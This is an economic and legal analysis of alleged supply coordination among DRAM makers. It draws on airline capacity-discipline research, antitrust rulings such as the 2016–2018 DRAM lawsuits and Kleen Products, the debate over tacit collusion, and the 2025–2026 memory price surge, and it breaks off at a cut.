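A firm will try cutting output even if it has only a slim hope that rivals will follow, because it can reverse the cut. Cutting investment is harder to reverse, so the firm needs to be confident that they will follow. A promise from rivals would provide that confidence, but so might a long history of rivals following its cuts.

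A memory chip maker can restore idle wafer starts in about two quarters, while replacing a cancelled factory takes about three years. Cancelling a factory is still less risky than closing one, because the maker keeps the money it would have spent and may have been right to wait. Selling or dismantling a modern, profitable factory during a shortage would be much riskier, and investigators should ask why a maker did it.

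### What airlines said about capacity discipline

American airlines also talk about "capacity discipline", often on their quarterly earnings calls with investors. In April 2008, for example, a Delta executive said that the airline could not solve the industry's problems alone and that a 10% capacity cut across the industry would help.

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether talk of capacity discipline preceded cuts in seats. They collected 503 transcripts from 11 airlines for 2002–2016, searched them for phrases about capacity discipline and read the results. About a third of the transcripts qualified, which required all three researchers to agree.

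The study looked mainly at the legacy airlines, the older carriers with national networks. Different combinations of them serve different routes, so the study could compare routes within the same quarter. Suppose Delta and United both talk about capacity discipline and American does not. In the next quarter, a route served by Delta and United counts as affected, while one served by Delta and American does not. A recession or a rise in fuel prices should affect both routes, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

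When all the legacy airlines on a route had talked about capacity discipline, they offered about 2% fewer seats in the next quarter. The effect is small, but Azevedo and colleagues note that it is more than half the average variation between quarters.

Aryal and colleagues found the cut in seats only on routes where all of the airlines had spoken to investors. If each airline had simply been telling investors its plans and then carrying them out, seats should also have fallen on routes where only some of them had spoken.

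The size of the effect is less certain. An early draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2018), put it at 1.13–1.45%. A later working paper by Ciliberto, Aryal and Leyden gave 1.79%, and the 2021 version of *Coordinated Capacity Reductions* gave 2.02%, or 1.50% with stricter controls. The effect also did not hold up when the researchers compared pairs of cities instead of pairs of airports. Some of the missing seats may have moved to another airport in the same city, in which case passengers lost less than the main estimate suggests.

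A more basic objection is that airlines do not mention capacity discipline at random. Two airlines may both mention it because they expect weak demand on the routes they share, and would have cut seats there anyway. Comparing routes reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The study also does not establish an illegal agreement, since airlines could have learned from each other's calls and adapted without committing to anything.

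Azevedo and colleagues summarise a study of American chicken producers that found a similar link. When producers used words such as "cut" and "discipline" 1% more often, output was 1–1.5% lower. But executives talk more about cuts when they are already planning them, so those plans probably explain at least part of the link.

### Repeating the study on memory makers

Researchers could apply the airline method to memory in four steps:

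1. Collect every maker's earnings calls and conference talks over several cycles.
2. Have people who do not know what happened next classify the statements. They should separate a maker's own plans from remarks about what rivals or the industry should do.
3. Forecast each maker's output and investment using only information available at the time.
4. Compare actual results with the forecasts after quarters in which all the makers had talked about discipline, and after quarters in which only one or two had.

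The delay between statements and results has to be longer than for airlines, which can change their seats by the next quarter.

A memory study would also have far fewer comparisons to make, because DRAM is close to a single world market, while the airline researchers had many routes in each quarter. Suppose bit output typically differs from the forecast by 10%, and the makers all talk about discipline in half of the quarters. Researchers would need about 400 quarters of data, or a century, to distinguish a 2% cut from chance, but only about 16 quarters for a 10% cut. Treating DRAM and NAND as separate markets would help, since different makers sell them, but the study could still detect only large effects.

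Azevedo and colleagues have already done part of the second step. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to score nearly 500,000 corporate transcripts from 2002 to 2025 for signs that a company was trying to coordinate with competitors. The model gave 4,360 of them at least 75 out of 100. Many of these scores were flukes, and only 600 transcripts still averaged 75 after ten more attempts. Harrington then read the excerpts from the 301 with the highest averages and judged that 109 contained collusive content.

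Six of the 109 came from Micron, more than from any other company except GOL. In December 2012, a Micron executive told a conference that nobody would build DRAM capacity "for the foreseeable future". In November 2022, during a slump, Micron said of its supply cuts, "we can't do it alone". On the same day, at another company presentation, Western Digital said that all NAND makers were slowing down and that the industry was "reacting well".

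None of the 109 transcripts came from Samsung or SK hynix, so the screen found calls for restraint from one large DRAM maker but no replies from the other two. This evidence is weaker than that from Brazil, where both leading airlines spoke. The lack of replies does not prove much either, because in a test the screen confirmed only 17 of the 135 transcripts that human readers had considered collusive.

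The results also depend on the model. Given the same instructions and one attempt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 42 of those 135 transcripts, the larger GPT-4o flagged 16, and the newer GPT-5.2 flagged one. Researchers should therefore use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. Harrington rejected 64% of the transcripts he checked, mostly because the company had discussed only its own plans or the state of the market. He also knew that the model had given them high scores, which may have influenced him.

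A broader screen, described in ProMarket, searches earnings calls for 108 pairs of words about strategy and 503 about competition. About 20% of more than 366,000 calls contained both kinds. A list that long is of little use until someone narrows it, for example to rivals that start using the same language at the same time.

### When sharing information may help buyers

Executives' public statements also give rivals information about demand, and better forecasts don't necessarily reduce output. Pedro Gardete, an economist then at Stanford, studied this in the DRAM industry. Makers usually know a lot about their rivals' technology and costs, but little about their rivals' customers.

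Pooling forecasts can reduce errors. If seven makers each forecast demand with a typical error of 15%, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the makers read the same market reports, the typical error of the average is about 11%.

Gardete points out in *Should Capital-Intensive Firms Share Demand Information with Their Competitors?* that better information does not necessarily benefit rivals. If all the makers learn that demand is strong, they may all expand and drive down the price. Zimmerman reports that DRAM makers generally avoided sharing information for a related reason, fearing that a shared mistake would leave everyone with too many chips.

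In *Competing Under Asymmetric Information*, Gardete modelled the production and capacity decisions of seven memory chip makers between 1991 and 2011. He inferred how much each knew by comparing its actual decisions with the model's predictions, then calculated what would have happened if they had shared what they knew. He found that both the chip makers and their customers would have gained. The chip makers would have gained because extra output lowered the price only slowly, as computer makers could absorb a surplus by putting more memory in each machine.

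This gives memory makers an innocent reason to discuss demand in public, so their statements are harder to interpret than similar ones by airlines. But the result comes from a simulation and concerns information about demand, not plans to cut production. The study period also includes the cartel of 1998–2002, whose members could have used better forecasts to coordinate more effectively, which would not have helped buyers.

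Gardete's finding also weakens the defence that each maker restrains output independently. If the price falls only slowly as output grows, demand is fairly elastic, and a maker gains little by holding back alone. The makers would struggle to argue both that sharing information is harmless because demand is elastic and that their restraint is independent because demand is inelastic. They could reply that demand has changed since 2011, because cloud companies have less choice than PC makers.

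### Capacity cuts in court

Containerboard, the heavy paper in cardboard boxes, resembles memory chips in that a few firms make a standard product in expensive factories and buyers have no good substitute. Between 2004 and 2010, the American makers tried to raise prices 15 times and succeeded nine times, while North American capacity fell.

Buyers sued in 2010, alleging that the makers had agreed to raise prices and to reduce supply by "cutting capacity, slowing back production", idling plants and limiting inventory, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Kleen Products LLC et al v. International Paper et al* (2017). Most makers settled, but Georgia-Pacific and WestRock did not.

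The buyers obtained years of internal documents. Their expert calculated that the accused firms had cut capacity almost twice as much as other makers. Executives spoke by phone or met at trade events every few days. One executive wrote that "everybody needs to do the same thing". In performance reviews, Georgia-Pacific credited employees with securing price increases by keeping inventory low.

The trial court still dismissed the case in August 2017, finding that the evidence did not "point unerringly to express collusion", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rejection of Containerboard Conspiracy Claims Shows Difficulty of Getting an Antitrust Case*. The Seventh Circuit agreed the next year. To get to trial, the buyers needed evidence that tended to rule out independent action.

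Georgia-Pacific had an innocent explanation for its idle machines. Since 1999 it had tried to make only enough containerboard to fill its orders, and it filled every one. It closed no mills and bought another in 2007. It could have restarted its machines quickly if its rivals had not followed. The calls between the makers did not help the buyers much, because the makers regularly traded containerboard with each other and nobody could show that they had discussed anything illegal.

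The evidence against WestRock was stronger. It had closed seven mills, and one of its vice-presidents wrote that the company had "done [its] part". The court thought these closures and remarks supported an inference of conspiracy. But bankruptcy had released WestRock from liability for anything it did before June 2010, and the buyers could not show that it had rejoined a conspiracy afterwards. The case therefore shows that flexible cuts are poor evidence of an agreement, but it does not show this for mill closures.

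Airline passengers have got further in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2023), which concerns an alleged conspiracy to limit domestic capacity between 2009 and 2015. American and Southwest settled, while Delta and United asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. Delta and United attributed their cuts to weak demand, fuel prices and the financial crisis, and United called its decisions "perfectly rational Economics 101" (Skift, 2023). Both airlines had emerged from bankruptcy shortly before the alleged conspiracy began, which gave them a reason to be cautious.

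Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to dismiss the claims. She wrote that the airlines had practised capacity discipline "admittedly and openly", according to Courthouse News. The parties still disputed whether the airlines had agreed to it. A single airline that cut capacity would have lost sales and market share, so the increase in profits "hinged on several airlines" doing the same, according to a passage quoted by Hausfeld, a law firm for the passengers. In September 2025 she denied Delta and United permission for an immediate appeal (MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025)).

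Her reasoning relies on the self-interest test, and the two sides in a memory case would probably dispute the elasticity. If it were 0.3, Samsung could profit from holding back alone, and the argument would fail. If it were 1, none of the big three could profit from holding back unless the others did too. Buyers would then have evidence of coordination, but would still have to show that it came from an agreement rather than from each maker's expectation that the others would follow.

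## The price boom of 2016–2018 and why the courts dismissed the case

DRAM prices began to rise in mid-2016 and kept rising for at least six quarters. It was the first long boom with only three large makers. In 2018 buyers in the United States and Canada sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they had agreed to hold back supply. Courts in both countries rejected the claims before the buyers could obtain the makers' internal documents, so the evidence consists mostly of prices, output and public statements.

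### What the buyers alleged

The main American suit came from people who had bought phones, computers and tablets containing DRAM. Judge Jeffrey White's order in *In re: Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Indirect Purchaser Litigation* (2020) sets out their allegations. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint assumes that its factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish them.

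According to the buyers, the makers competed hard for market share before 2016, and the price of a DRAM chip fell from $2.50 to $1.00 between 2014 and 2016. In late 2015 Samsung, which had about half the market, began stockpiling chips to reduce supply. Micron and SK hynix, with about a quarter each, did not follow, and the attempt failed. Samsung restricted supply again in the third quarter of 2016, and this time the other two followed a quarter later.

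Total supply kept growing, although lawyers on both sides called these moves supply cuts. The buyers alleged that the makers held supply growth to 15–20% a year while expecting demand to grow by 20–25%. SK hynix at first aimed for supply growth in the low 20% range, and the other two promised less than 20%. Prices then rose by 350%, and all three makers reported record revenue.

### China's inquiry

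On 22 December 2017 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, met Samsung to complain about memory prices, according to TrendForce (2018). The commission also enforced antitrust rules on pricing at the time. CGTN's *China anti-trust regulator questions Samsung about chip price fixing* reported that it was still unclear whether a formal investigation would follow.

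Samsung and the commission signed a memorandum of understanding on 2 February 2018. The buyers argued that it moderated prices and that the makers resumed competing once regulators were watching. TrendForce, in *NDRC and Samsung Are Said to Be Signing MOU* (2018), also expected the agreement to slow price increases, and thought that makers who could not raise prices might add capacity instead. But an official told Fan and Wang (*Chip cooperation with Samsung expands*, 2018) that the memorandum had nothing to do with memory prices. Caixin Global's *Samsung, State Planner Charge Up China Microchip Collaboration* (2018) described it as the successor to a 2015 cooperation agreement that had expired a year earlier.

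The formal antitrust investigation began in May 2018 under a different agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation. Its officials visited three of Micron's Chinese sales offices unannounced on 31 May, according to Micron's annual report for fiscal 2022. In November 2018 the head of the agency's anti-monopoly bureau announced "important" progress (Ma 2018, *Chipmaker probe continues apace*). The Financial Times quoted him as saying that the inquiry had produced "massive evidence", but Data Center Dynamics' *China says it has evidence of DRAM price fixing conspiracy* noted that he had presented none. In the autumn of 2022 Micron was still telling investors that it was cooperating with the investigation.

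The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was still about $8.20 in September 2018, seven months after the memorandum and four months after the formal investigation began, and only then fell by two-thirds. This does not fit the buyers' claim that prices began falling soon after China intervened. The pressure may have persuaded the makers to add capacity, which would have lowered prices later, but most memory booms end without regulators intervening. China's decision to investigate is also weak evidence of collusion, because China was the world's largest chip importer and wanted lower prices whatever had caused the increase.

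### What a complaint has to show

The American case depended on two earlier rulings. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough, and that a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible and not merely conceivable. The court was concerned that defendants might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of handing over years of documents.

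The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule in *Musical Instruments* (2015) to guitar makers that had adopted similar advertised-price policies. It held that plus factors must be consistent with explicit coordination and largely inconsistent with firms acting on their own. A firm may lawfully raise its price hoping that rivals will follow, and the rivals may do the same in response.

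This standard is difficult to meet with market data, which can look the same whether the makers formed a cartel or coordinated tacitly. Buyers need evidence of contact between the makers, but most of it would be in the makers' own files, which buyers cannot demand until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A dismissal at this stage is therefore only weak evidence that no agreement existed.

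### The eight plus factors

White dismissed an early version of the complaint but let the buyers amend it. In November 2020 he accepted that if DRAM prices were too high, the buyers had probably overpaid for their devices, but he again found no plausible agreement. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022). The table compares White's findings with the appeals court's, as summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Ninth Circuit Analyzes Parallel Conduct Allegations and Does Not Find “Something More”* (2022).

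| Plus factor | District court, 2020 | Appeals court, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung leaked a plan to raise prices | No support: one firm acted alone, and the alleged agreement concerned output | No support, for the same reasons |
| Unprecedented cuts in supply growth and investment | Weak support: the alleged plan was simple, and the market had become more concentrated | The makers announced cuts one after another, so they may have followed the leader |
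| Cuts too risky without an agreement | No support: Samsung had already held back alone | Less risky than the buyers claimed |
| Public invitations and assurances | Consistent with ordinary comments on the market | The makers would probably have said the same without a conspiracy |
| Changed conduct at the start and end | Weak support | Consistent with conscious parallelism both times |
| Exchanges of information | No specific conversation alleged | No actual exchange alleged |
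| Only three large makers | Also makes lawful parallel conduct more likely | Consistent with either explanation |
| Old price-fixing convictions | Make a conspiracy more likely, but are not enough | Some circumstantial support |

The buyers argued that the makers had acted against their own interests by holding back supply, and estimated the forgone profits at $47 million, $30 million and $27 million. Both courts replied that Samsung had already restrained supply alone in 2015 and survived, so doing it again was not reckless. The appeals court accepted that Micron and SK hynix could rationally have tried to take Samsung's customers, but thought it was also rational to follow Samsung and focus on profit.

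The three losses were also small compared with what a successful cut could earn. If a maker sells $5 billion of DRAM in a quarter, a 1% price increase adds $50 million in revenue, more than the largest of them. A cut therefore made sense for Samsung even if there was only a modest chance that the others would follow.

The courts did not really explain why Micron and SK hynix followed Samsung in 2016 but not during the failed attempt in 2015. The buyers attributed the change to an agreement. White pointed to consolidation, since the complaint counted eleven DRAM makers in 2012 and three in 2018. But prices fell by 60% after Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in 2013, when the market already had three large makers. Consolidation made restraint easier, but it cannot by itself explain why restraint began in 2016. The low price is a better explanation, because by 2016 the makers had less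 to lose by selling fewer chips.

White's treatment of the leak is also open to criticism. He could not see why rivals would take a planned price increase as a signal to reduce output. But a large maker that wants a higher price usually has to sell less, and an e-mail from the 1998–2002 cartel described raising prices "by stopping dumping". His stronger objection was that the buyers did not allege that the analyst had published the leak or that Micron and SK hynix had received it.

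The public statements came mostly from earnings calls and investor presentations. In March 2016 Micron told investors it would be "foolish" to cut capacity before its rivals, but added that it was not focused on market share. In 2017 it praised the balance between supply and demand "as long as capital discipline is exercised". Samsung told investors it had no plans to add capacity and would not fight for volume. White thought Micron clearly wanted its rivals to compete less, but he saw no sign that any maker felt obliged to keep its word. Micron had repeatedly said it was guessing at its rivals' plans from public sources.

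The buyers' evidence of private contact was that the companies met six times a year at JEDEC, which sets technical standards for memory. A confidential witness said that people there "could talk to competitors" about future volumes. White replied that this did not mean they had, and that the complaint named no speaker, date or conversation. The old cartel worked mainly through contacts between pairs of companies, so the lack of evidence from industry meetings does little to show whether the companies colluded this time.

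The buyers asked White to consider all the factors together. Doing so could not help them much, because most of the factors, like the price tests, are about as likely under tacit coordination as under an agreement.

Companies and individuals that had bought DRAM directly from the makers brought a separate suit. The district court dismissed it in September 2021, and the appeal ended at both sides' request the next June, according to Micron. In Canada, the Federal Court refused to certify a class action in *Jensen v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd* (2021) and called the claims speculative. The judge found it "telling" that Canada's Competition Bureau had not investigated. The buyers lost their appeal (Royal and Urbanski, *Federal Court of Appeal upholds decision to deny certification*, 2023). Quebec's Court of Appeal rejected a similar case in 2023, and Fasken stressed in *Failure to allege sufficient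 facts dooms Quebec price fixing class action* (2023) that no public authority anywhere had identified a conspiracy. China's regulator had by then been investigating for almost five years without publishing a finding.

The makers have since called the 2026 suit a "repackaged version" of the American one (Vickers, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*), though a 2026 ruling distinguished the two cases.

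### Which explanation fits best

The alleged restraint was probably too small to account for most of the price increase. If supply grew by 17.5% a year while demand at an unchanged price grew by 22.5%, supply would be about 7% short after the 20 months covered by the suit. With the widest gap the buyers alleged, 15% against 25%, it would be 13% short. These shortfalls would raise the price by about 26% and 59% if the price elasticity of demand were 0.3, but by only 7% and 15% if it were 1.

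For a 7% shortfall to raise prices by 350%, the elasticity would have to be about 0.05, which is implausibly low over 20 months. Demand must have been much stronger than the makers expected, or buyers stocked up, or the 350% describes an unusually volatile product. IC Insights, a research firm cited by Asia Times, estimated that DRAM prices rose by nearly 50% in 2017, which is much easier to reconcile with the alleged shortfall. Some of the increase was a recovery from the slump. A $1.00 chip that rose by 350% would cost $4.50, or 80% more than in 2014.

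A shortfall of 7% is within the range of 0.8–13.6% that the direct buyers' economist estimated for the 1998–2002 cartel. An agreement could therefore have done real harm in 2016–2018 even if it caused only a small part of the boom.

Some evidence points to a physical limit on output, especially later in the boom. SK hynix told investors that new chip generations were raising output more slowly, so the shortage would probably last. In February 2018 TrendForce reported that DRAM was still undersupplied because new output had not yet arrived. A new site that produced its first chips in 2017 would have needed approval around 2014, just before the price fell by 60%. Makers acting independently had good reason not to build then. But Samsung's statement that it did not plan to add capacity describes a choice, and a maker can add machines to an existing clean room much sooner than it can build a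 new factory.

Whether each maker gained by holding back supply on its own depends on the date. The table uses the market shares in the complaint to show how much extra revenue a maker would earn by selling one more chip.

| Chip price | Elasticity | Samsung | Micron or SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.3 | −$0.67 | $0.17 |
| $1.00 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| $4.50 | 0.3 | −$3.00 | $0.75 |
| $4.50 | 1 | $2.25 | $3.38 |

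If a chip has a running cost of $0.70 (an invented figure), Samsung gains by limiting output at the low price of 2016, whether the elasticity of demand is 0.3 or 1, so self-interest is enough to explain its cuts. Micron and SK hynix also gain by limiting output at an elasticity of 0.3, but at 1 they do slightly better by selling more. Once the price reaches $4.50, all three would gain by selling more at an elasticity of 1. Independent restraint therefore explains the start of the boom better than its later stages, unless the factories were already full by then.

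The order of events suggests that Micron and SK hynix were following Samsung, but the one-quarter delay is less informative than the courts assumed. DRAM takes about a quarter to make. If the two makers supplied less in the fourth quarter because they had started fewer wafers, they must have decided that in the third, while Samsung was still making its own cut, and they may have been responding to the same low prices. If they held back finished chips instead, they had time to see what Samsung was doing. Monthly wafer starts and inventories for each maker would help show which they did.

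The makers' own statements are good evidence that some of the restraint was deliberate. Samsung appears to have acted independently. Micron and SK hynix did not try to take Samsung's customers as prices rose, and tacit coordination is the best explanation for this, though only modestly better than inelastic demand or slow technical progress.

An agreement is possible but has less support. The buyers could not identify any conversation about supply, and no maker is known to have confessed, despite the Chinese investigation and the lawsuits. In the old cartel's case, Micron applied for immunity in Europe in 2002, within three months of the first American subpoenas. The comparison is imperfect because an agreement among three firms would have fewer participants, and so fewer potential witnesses, than the old cartel did.

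### Should tacit coordination be illegal?

White acknowledged that conscious parallelism can harm consumers as much as a cartel does. He wrote that the law permits it "because there is no remedy" short of price controls. Legal scholars have debated this position for decades.

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, set out the classic defence of the rule in 1962. A firm with few rivals cannot sensibly choose a price or build a factory without considering how they will respond. If a court ordered it to stop coordinating, the firm would have to ignore facts that any rational business considers. The court could instead order it to charge a price close to cost, but then judges would be acting as utility regulators. Turner thought it made more sense to change the industry's structure than to punish firms for behaving rationally within it.

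Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit coordination is a choice, so penalties can deter it. He argued that a seller that raises its price expecting rivals to match it is in effect making an offer, and the rivals accept by raising theirs. White quoted this reasoning from Posner's 2002 judicial opinion but noted that courts generally require more than acceptance through conduct.

Posner later sided with Turner. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, he asked how a seller in a concentrated market could know which price was lawful if tacit collusion were illegal. He also worried that a ban would discourage newcomers, since a firm that entered and charged the going price could be breaking the law. In DRAM, a small maker that expanded as fast as it could but sold at boom prices could face the same risk.

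Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, made the fullest case for a broader rule in 2013. Buyers pay the same inflated price whether or not the sellers have talked, so he would have courts ask whether firms coordinated and how much harm they did. Fines and damages could deter coordination without a judge having to set prices. Kaplow also pointed out that the easier it is for firms to coordinate without talking, the less reason a court has to infer that they talked, so under present law coordination may be hardest to challenge in the most dangerous markets. The DRAM rulings illustrate this, because both courts thought an innocent explanation was more plausible with only three large makers.

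Defenders of the rule answer that courts would make too many mistakes without it. The 2016–2018 figures support this concern, since Micron's restraint looks self-interested at an elasticity of 0.3 but suggests coordination at an elasticity of 1. Kaplow replies that judges already make mistakes when they infer secret conversations from ambiguous evidence, and that they should compare the harm from both kinds of error.

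Fines deal with part of Turner's objection, because a court can fine a firm without prescribing its future prices. But a memory maker deciding on a factory in 2016 would have had to guess how much capacity a court would later consider enough, whereas firms can obey a ban on price-fixing agreements by not entering into any. The case for punishing tacit coordination is therefore weaker for investment than for prices.

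The US Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, which private plaintiffs cannot do under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, of using an investor call to propose ending a price war with its only major rival, and Valassis accepted an order not to do so again. Micron's remarks in 2016 and 2017 were much vaguer and often answered analysts' questions, so they would have made a weaker case. Competition authorities can also block mergers that leave too few firms, but Micron's purchase of Elpida went ahead in 2013.

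## The shortage of 2025–2026: what the tests show

DRAM costs far more now than it did at the peak of the 2016–2018 boom. Server memory reached about $1 per gigabit in 2018, while the average for all DRAM was $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Counterpoint estimates in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The increase is so large that demand must explain much of it, but manufacturers could still have raised prices further by limiting supply.

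### From the cuts of 2022 to record prices

Buyers who sued the makers in June 2026 say the alleged restraint began in 2022. Micron and SK hynix were losing money when they cut production late that year, and Samsung did not cut until months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. The contract price of the common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell to about $1.30 by September 2023. In October 2026 it reached a record $27.50, about 21 times as much. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48 in the eleven months to September 2026.

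The table shows industry revenue based on TrendForce's figures, taken from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), Evertiq (2026) and Evertiq's third-quarter report. The quarters in between are calculated from growth rates and market shares.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
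| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

Bit shipments grew much less than prices. At the end of 2025, Samsung's average price rose by about 40% in a quarter, while its bit shipments grew by a low single-digit percentage. Memory prices then rose by 80–90% in early 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). DRAM revenue rose by about as much, so bit shipments must have been roughly flat. In the third quarter, they grew by 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Some news reports set that 4% beside the 369% rise in revenue, which is measured over a year.

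The makers had almost no inventory left by November 2025. A year later, 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* that some sellers on the spot market were cutting prices to clear excess stock while buyers waited for further falls. The DDR4 chip still cost $42.71 on the spot market on 27 November, 55% more than October's contract price. According to 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), contract prices for PC memory rose in November for the eighth month in a row, but more slowly because PC demand was weak.

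### How many wafers HBM uses

An HBM chip takes up more silicon than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity because it needs room for vertical connections through the stack and a much wider interface. One bad layer can also spoil a whole stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E used about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and that it expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4.

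Suppose a maker starts 100 wafers, and that each holds 30 units of conventional DRAM or 10 units of HBM.

| Wafers used for HBM | Conventional output | HBM output | Total output | Change in conventional output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 100 | 2,800 | – |
| 20 | 2,400 | 200 | 2,600 | −11% |
| 30 | 2,100 | 300 | 2,400 | −22% |

Each extra unit of HBM displaces three units of conventional DRAM, but technical progress can hide the loss. If a new chip generation fits 10% more bits on every wafer, moving ten of every 100 wafers to HBM reduces conventional output by only 1%. A maker can therefore report steady conventional output in a year when that output would otherwise have grown.

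Whether a maker would move those wafers for its own profit depends on prices. At a ratio of three to one, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabit as conventional DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. When DRAM cost 20–30 cents a gigabit, HBM had to sell for only 60–90 cents. Tom's Hardware argues that HBM's much higher margins gave every maker an independent reason to switch. That was a good explanation while conventional memory was cheap.

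By late 2026, higher revenue per wafer was no longer a reason to make HBM instead of other DRAM. At the average DRAM price of $1.90 a gigabit, HBM would have to sell for $5.70 a gigabit to earn as much per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3.00–5.50 for HBM4 in 2027, so a wafer of HBM4 would earn less than a wafer of average DRAM, even before counting the extra cost of stacking.

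The makers may still have good reasons to keep switching wafers to HBM. They have promised HBM to large customers, and its price changes more slowly than that of conventional memory. AI servers also need both kinds, so cutting HBM output would reduce the number of servers that use conventional DRAM. But whether HBM is the more profitable use of a wafer depends on the year, so anyone who defends the switch on that ground needs to specify the year.

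### The run-down of DDR4

All three large makers were winding down DDR4 by 2025. In September 2026, DDR4 cost about $3.25 per gigabit, compared with $3.00 for DDR5. Older memory usually gets cheaper as customers switch to newer chips, so the higher price suggests that supply fell faster than demand. The cartel of 1998–2002 also had its clearest effect on the oldest chip.

But a maker acting alone could easily have made the same choice. A wafer of DDR5 brings in more money than a wafer of DDR4, despite the lower price, if it holds at least 8% more bits, and newer generations usually gain more than that. Many DDR4 buyers also cannot switch quickly because their devices do not accept DDR5. A few such buyers can keep the price high after most customers have left.

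The lawsuit alleges that the makers cut older memory by far more than the growth of HBM required. An analyst could test this by following the wafers:

unexplained cut = fall in DDR4 wafers − rise in HBM and newer DRAM wafers − wafers lost to conversion

Suppose a maker stops using 60,000 wafers a month for DDR4. If it adds 30,000 for HBM and 20,000 for DDR5, and loses 8,000 while converting lines, only 2,000 remain unexplained. If HBM and DDR5 together take only 25,000, with the same conversion loss, the unexplained cut is 27,000, and the maker has probably left lines idle. The makers do not publish wafer starts by product, so finding out whether they moved capacity or left it idle requires their internal records or a good survey.

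### Separating demand from the price of memory

Spending by the large cloud companies is the most common measure of AI demand. In August, TrendForce forecast that their capital expenditure would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These figures include the cost of memory, so higher memory prices look like higher demand. The table separates memory from other spending, using TrendForce's estimates of memory's share and setting total spending in 2025 at 100.

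| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | – | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | Less than 100 | 105 | 95 |

Cloud spending on everything except memory would grow modestly in 2026 and fall by about a tenth in 2027. Most of the growth in total cloud spending would therefore go to memory, and much of that would come from higher prices. Because total cloud spending partly reflects memory prices, it is not an independent explanation for them.

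Physical measures avoid this problem. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK hynix told investors that cloud companies' secured power capacity was growing by more than 100% a year. Each AI server also needs more memory. Counterpoint estimates that cloud AI systems now have two GPUs for each central processor, down from four, 凤凰网科技 reported. If DRAM per central processor also nearly tripled, as it has in Nvidia's newest racks, the same system would need nearly six times as much conventional DRAM per GPU.

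Orders are less reliable. SK hynix put its customers' demand at more than twice what it could supply. Buyers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order double, and they may place the same order with several suppliers. SK hynix reduces this risk by asking for deposits in its long-term agreements. But when it says production is "effectively sold out" until 2029, it is also counting quantities still under negotiation.

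The long-term agreements themselves are better evidence of demand, because they commit buyers to pay.

| Maker | Agreements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Ten large customers, ten more in talks | 60–70% of capacity, planned |
| SK hynix | 14 customers, usually for five years | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Micron | 26 agreements, some to 2031 | About $150 billion of remaining orders |

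Chen (2026) reports Samsung's planned coverage in *Samsung*, and Asztalos (2026) reports its customer numbers in *Továbbra sem látszik a memóriaválság vége*. After signing the agreements, North American cloud companies ordered more server memory outside them, and Evertiq reported that these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

### How large a supply cut would explain the prices?

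The lawsuit alleges that DRAM prices rose by about 700% over four years. That figure depends on the product and the dates. The price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose by about 570% between September 2021 and October 2026, but by about 2,000% from its low point in September 2023.

A 700% increase makes the price eight times as high. If demand had not changed, the required supply would be

new supply = old supply × 8^−elasticity

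At an elasticity of 1, supply would have to fall by 87.5%, and at 0.2 by 34%. Consumer sales give a rough idea of which elasticity is closer. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20% while the price of a DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold. If memory prices caused the whole fall and each device kept the same amount of memory, the elasticity would be about 0.13. But TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* notes that buyers also moved to smaller memory modules. If memory per device also fell by 20%, the elasticity would be 0.26. A short-run elasticity of about 0.2 is therefore reasonable, though people may also have bought fewer phones and PCs for other reasons.

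The table also includes two calculations for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Both use an assumed 10% growth in DRAM shipments, which implies that the price per bit rose about 4.2-fold.

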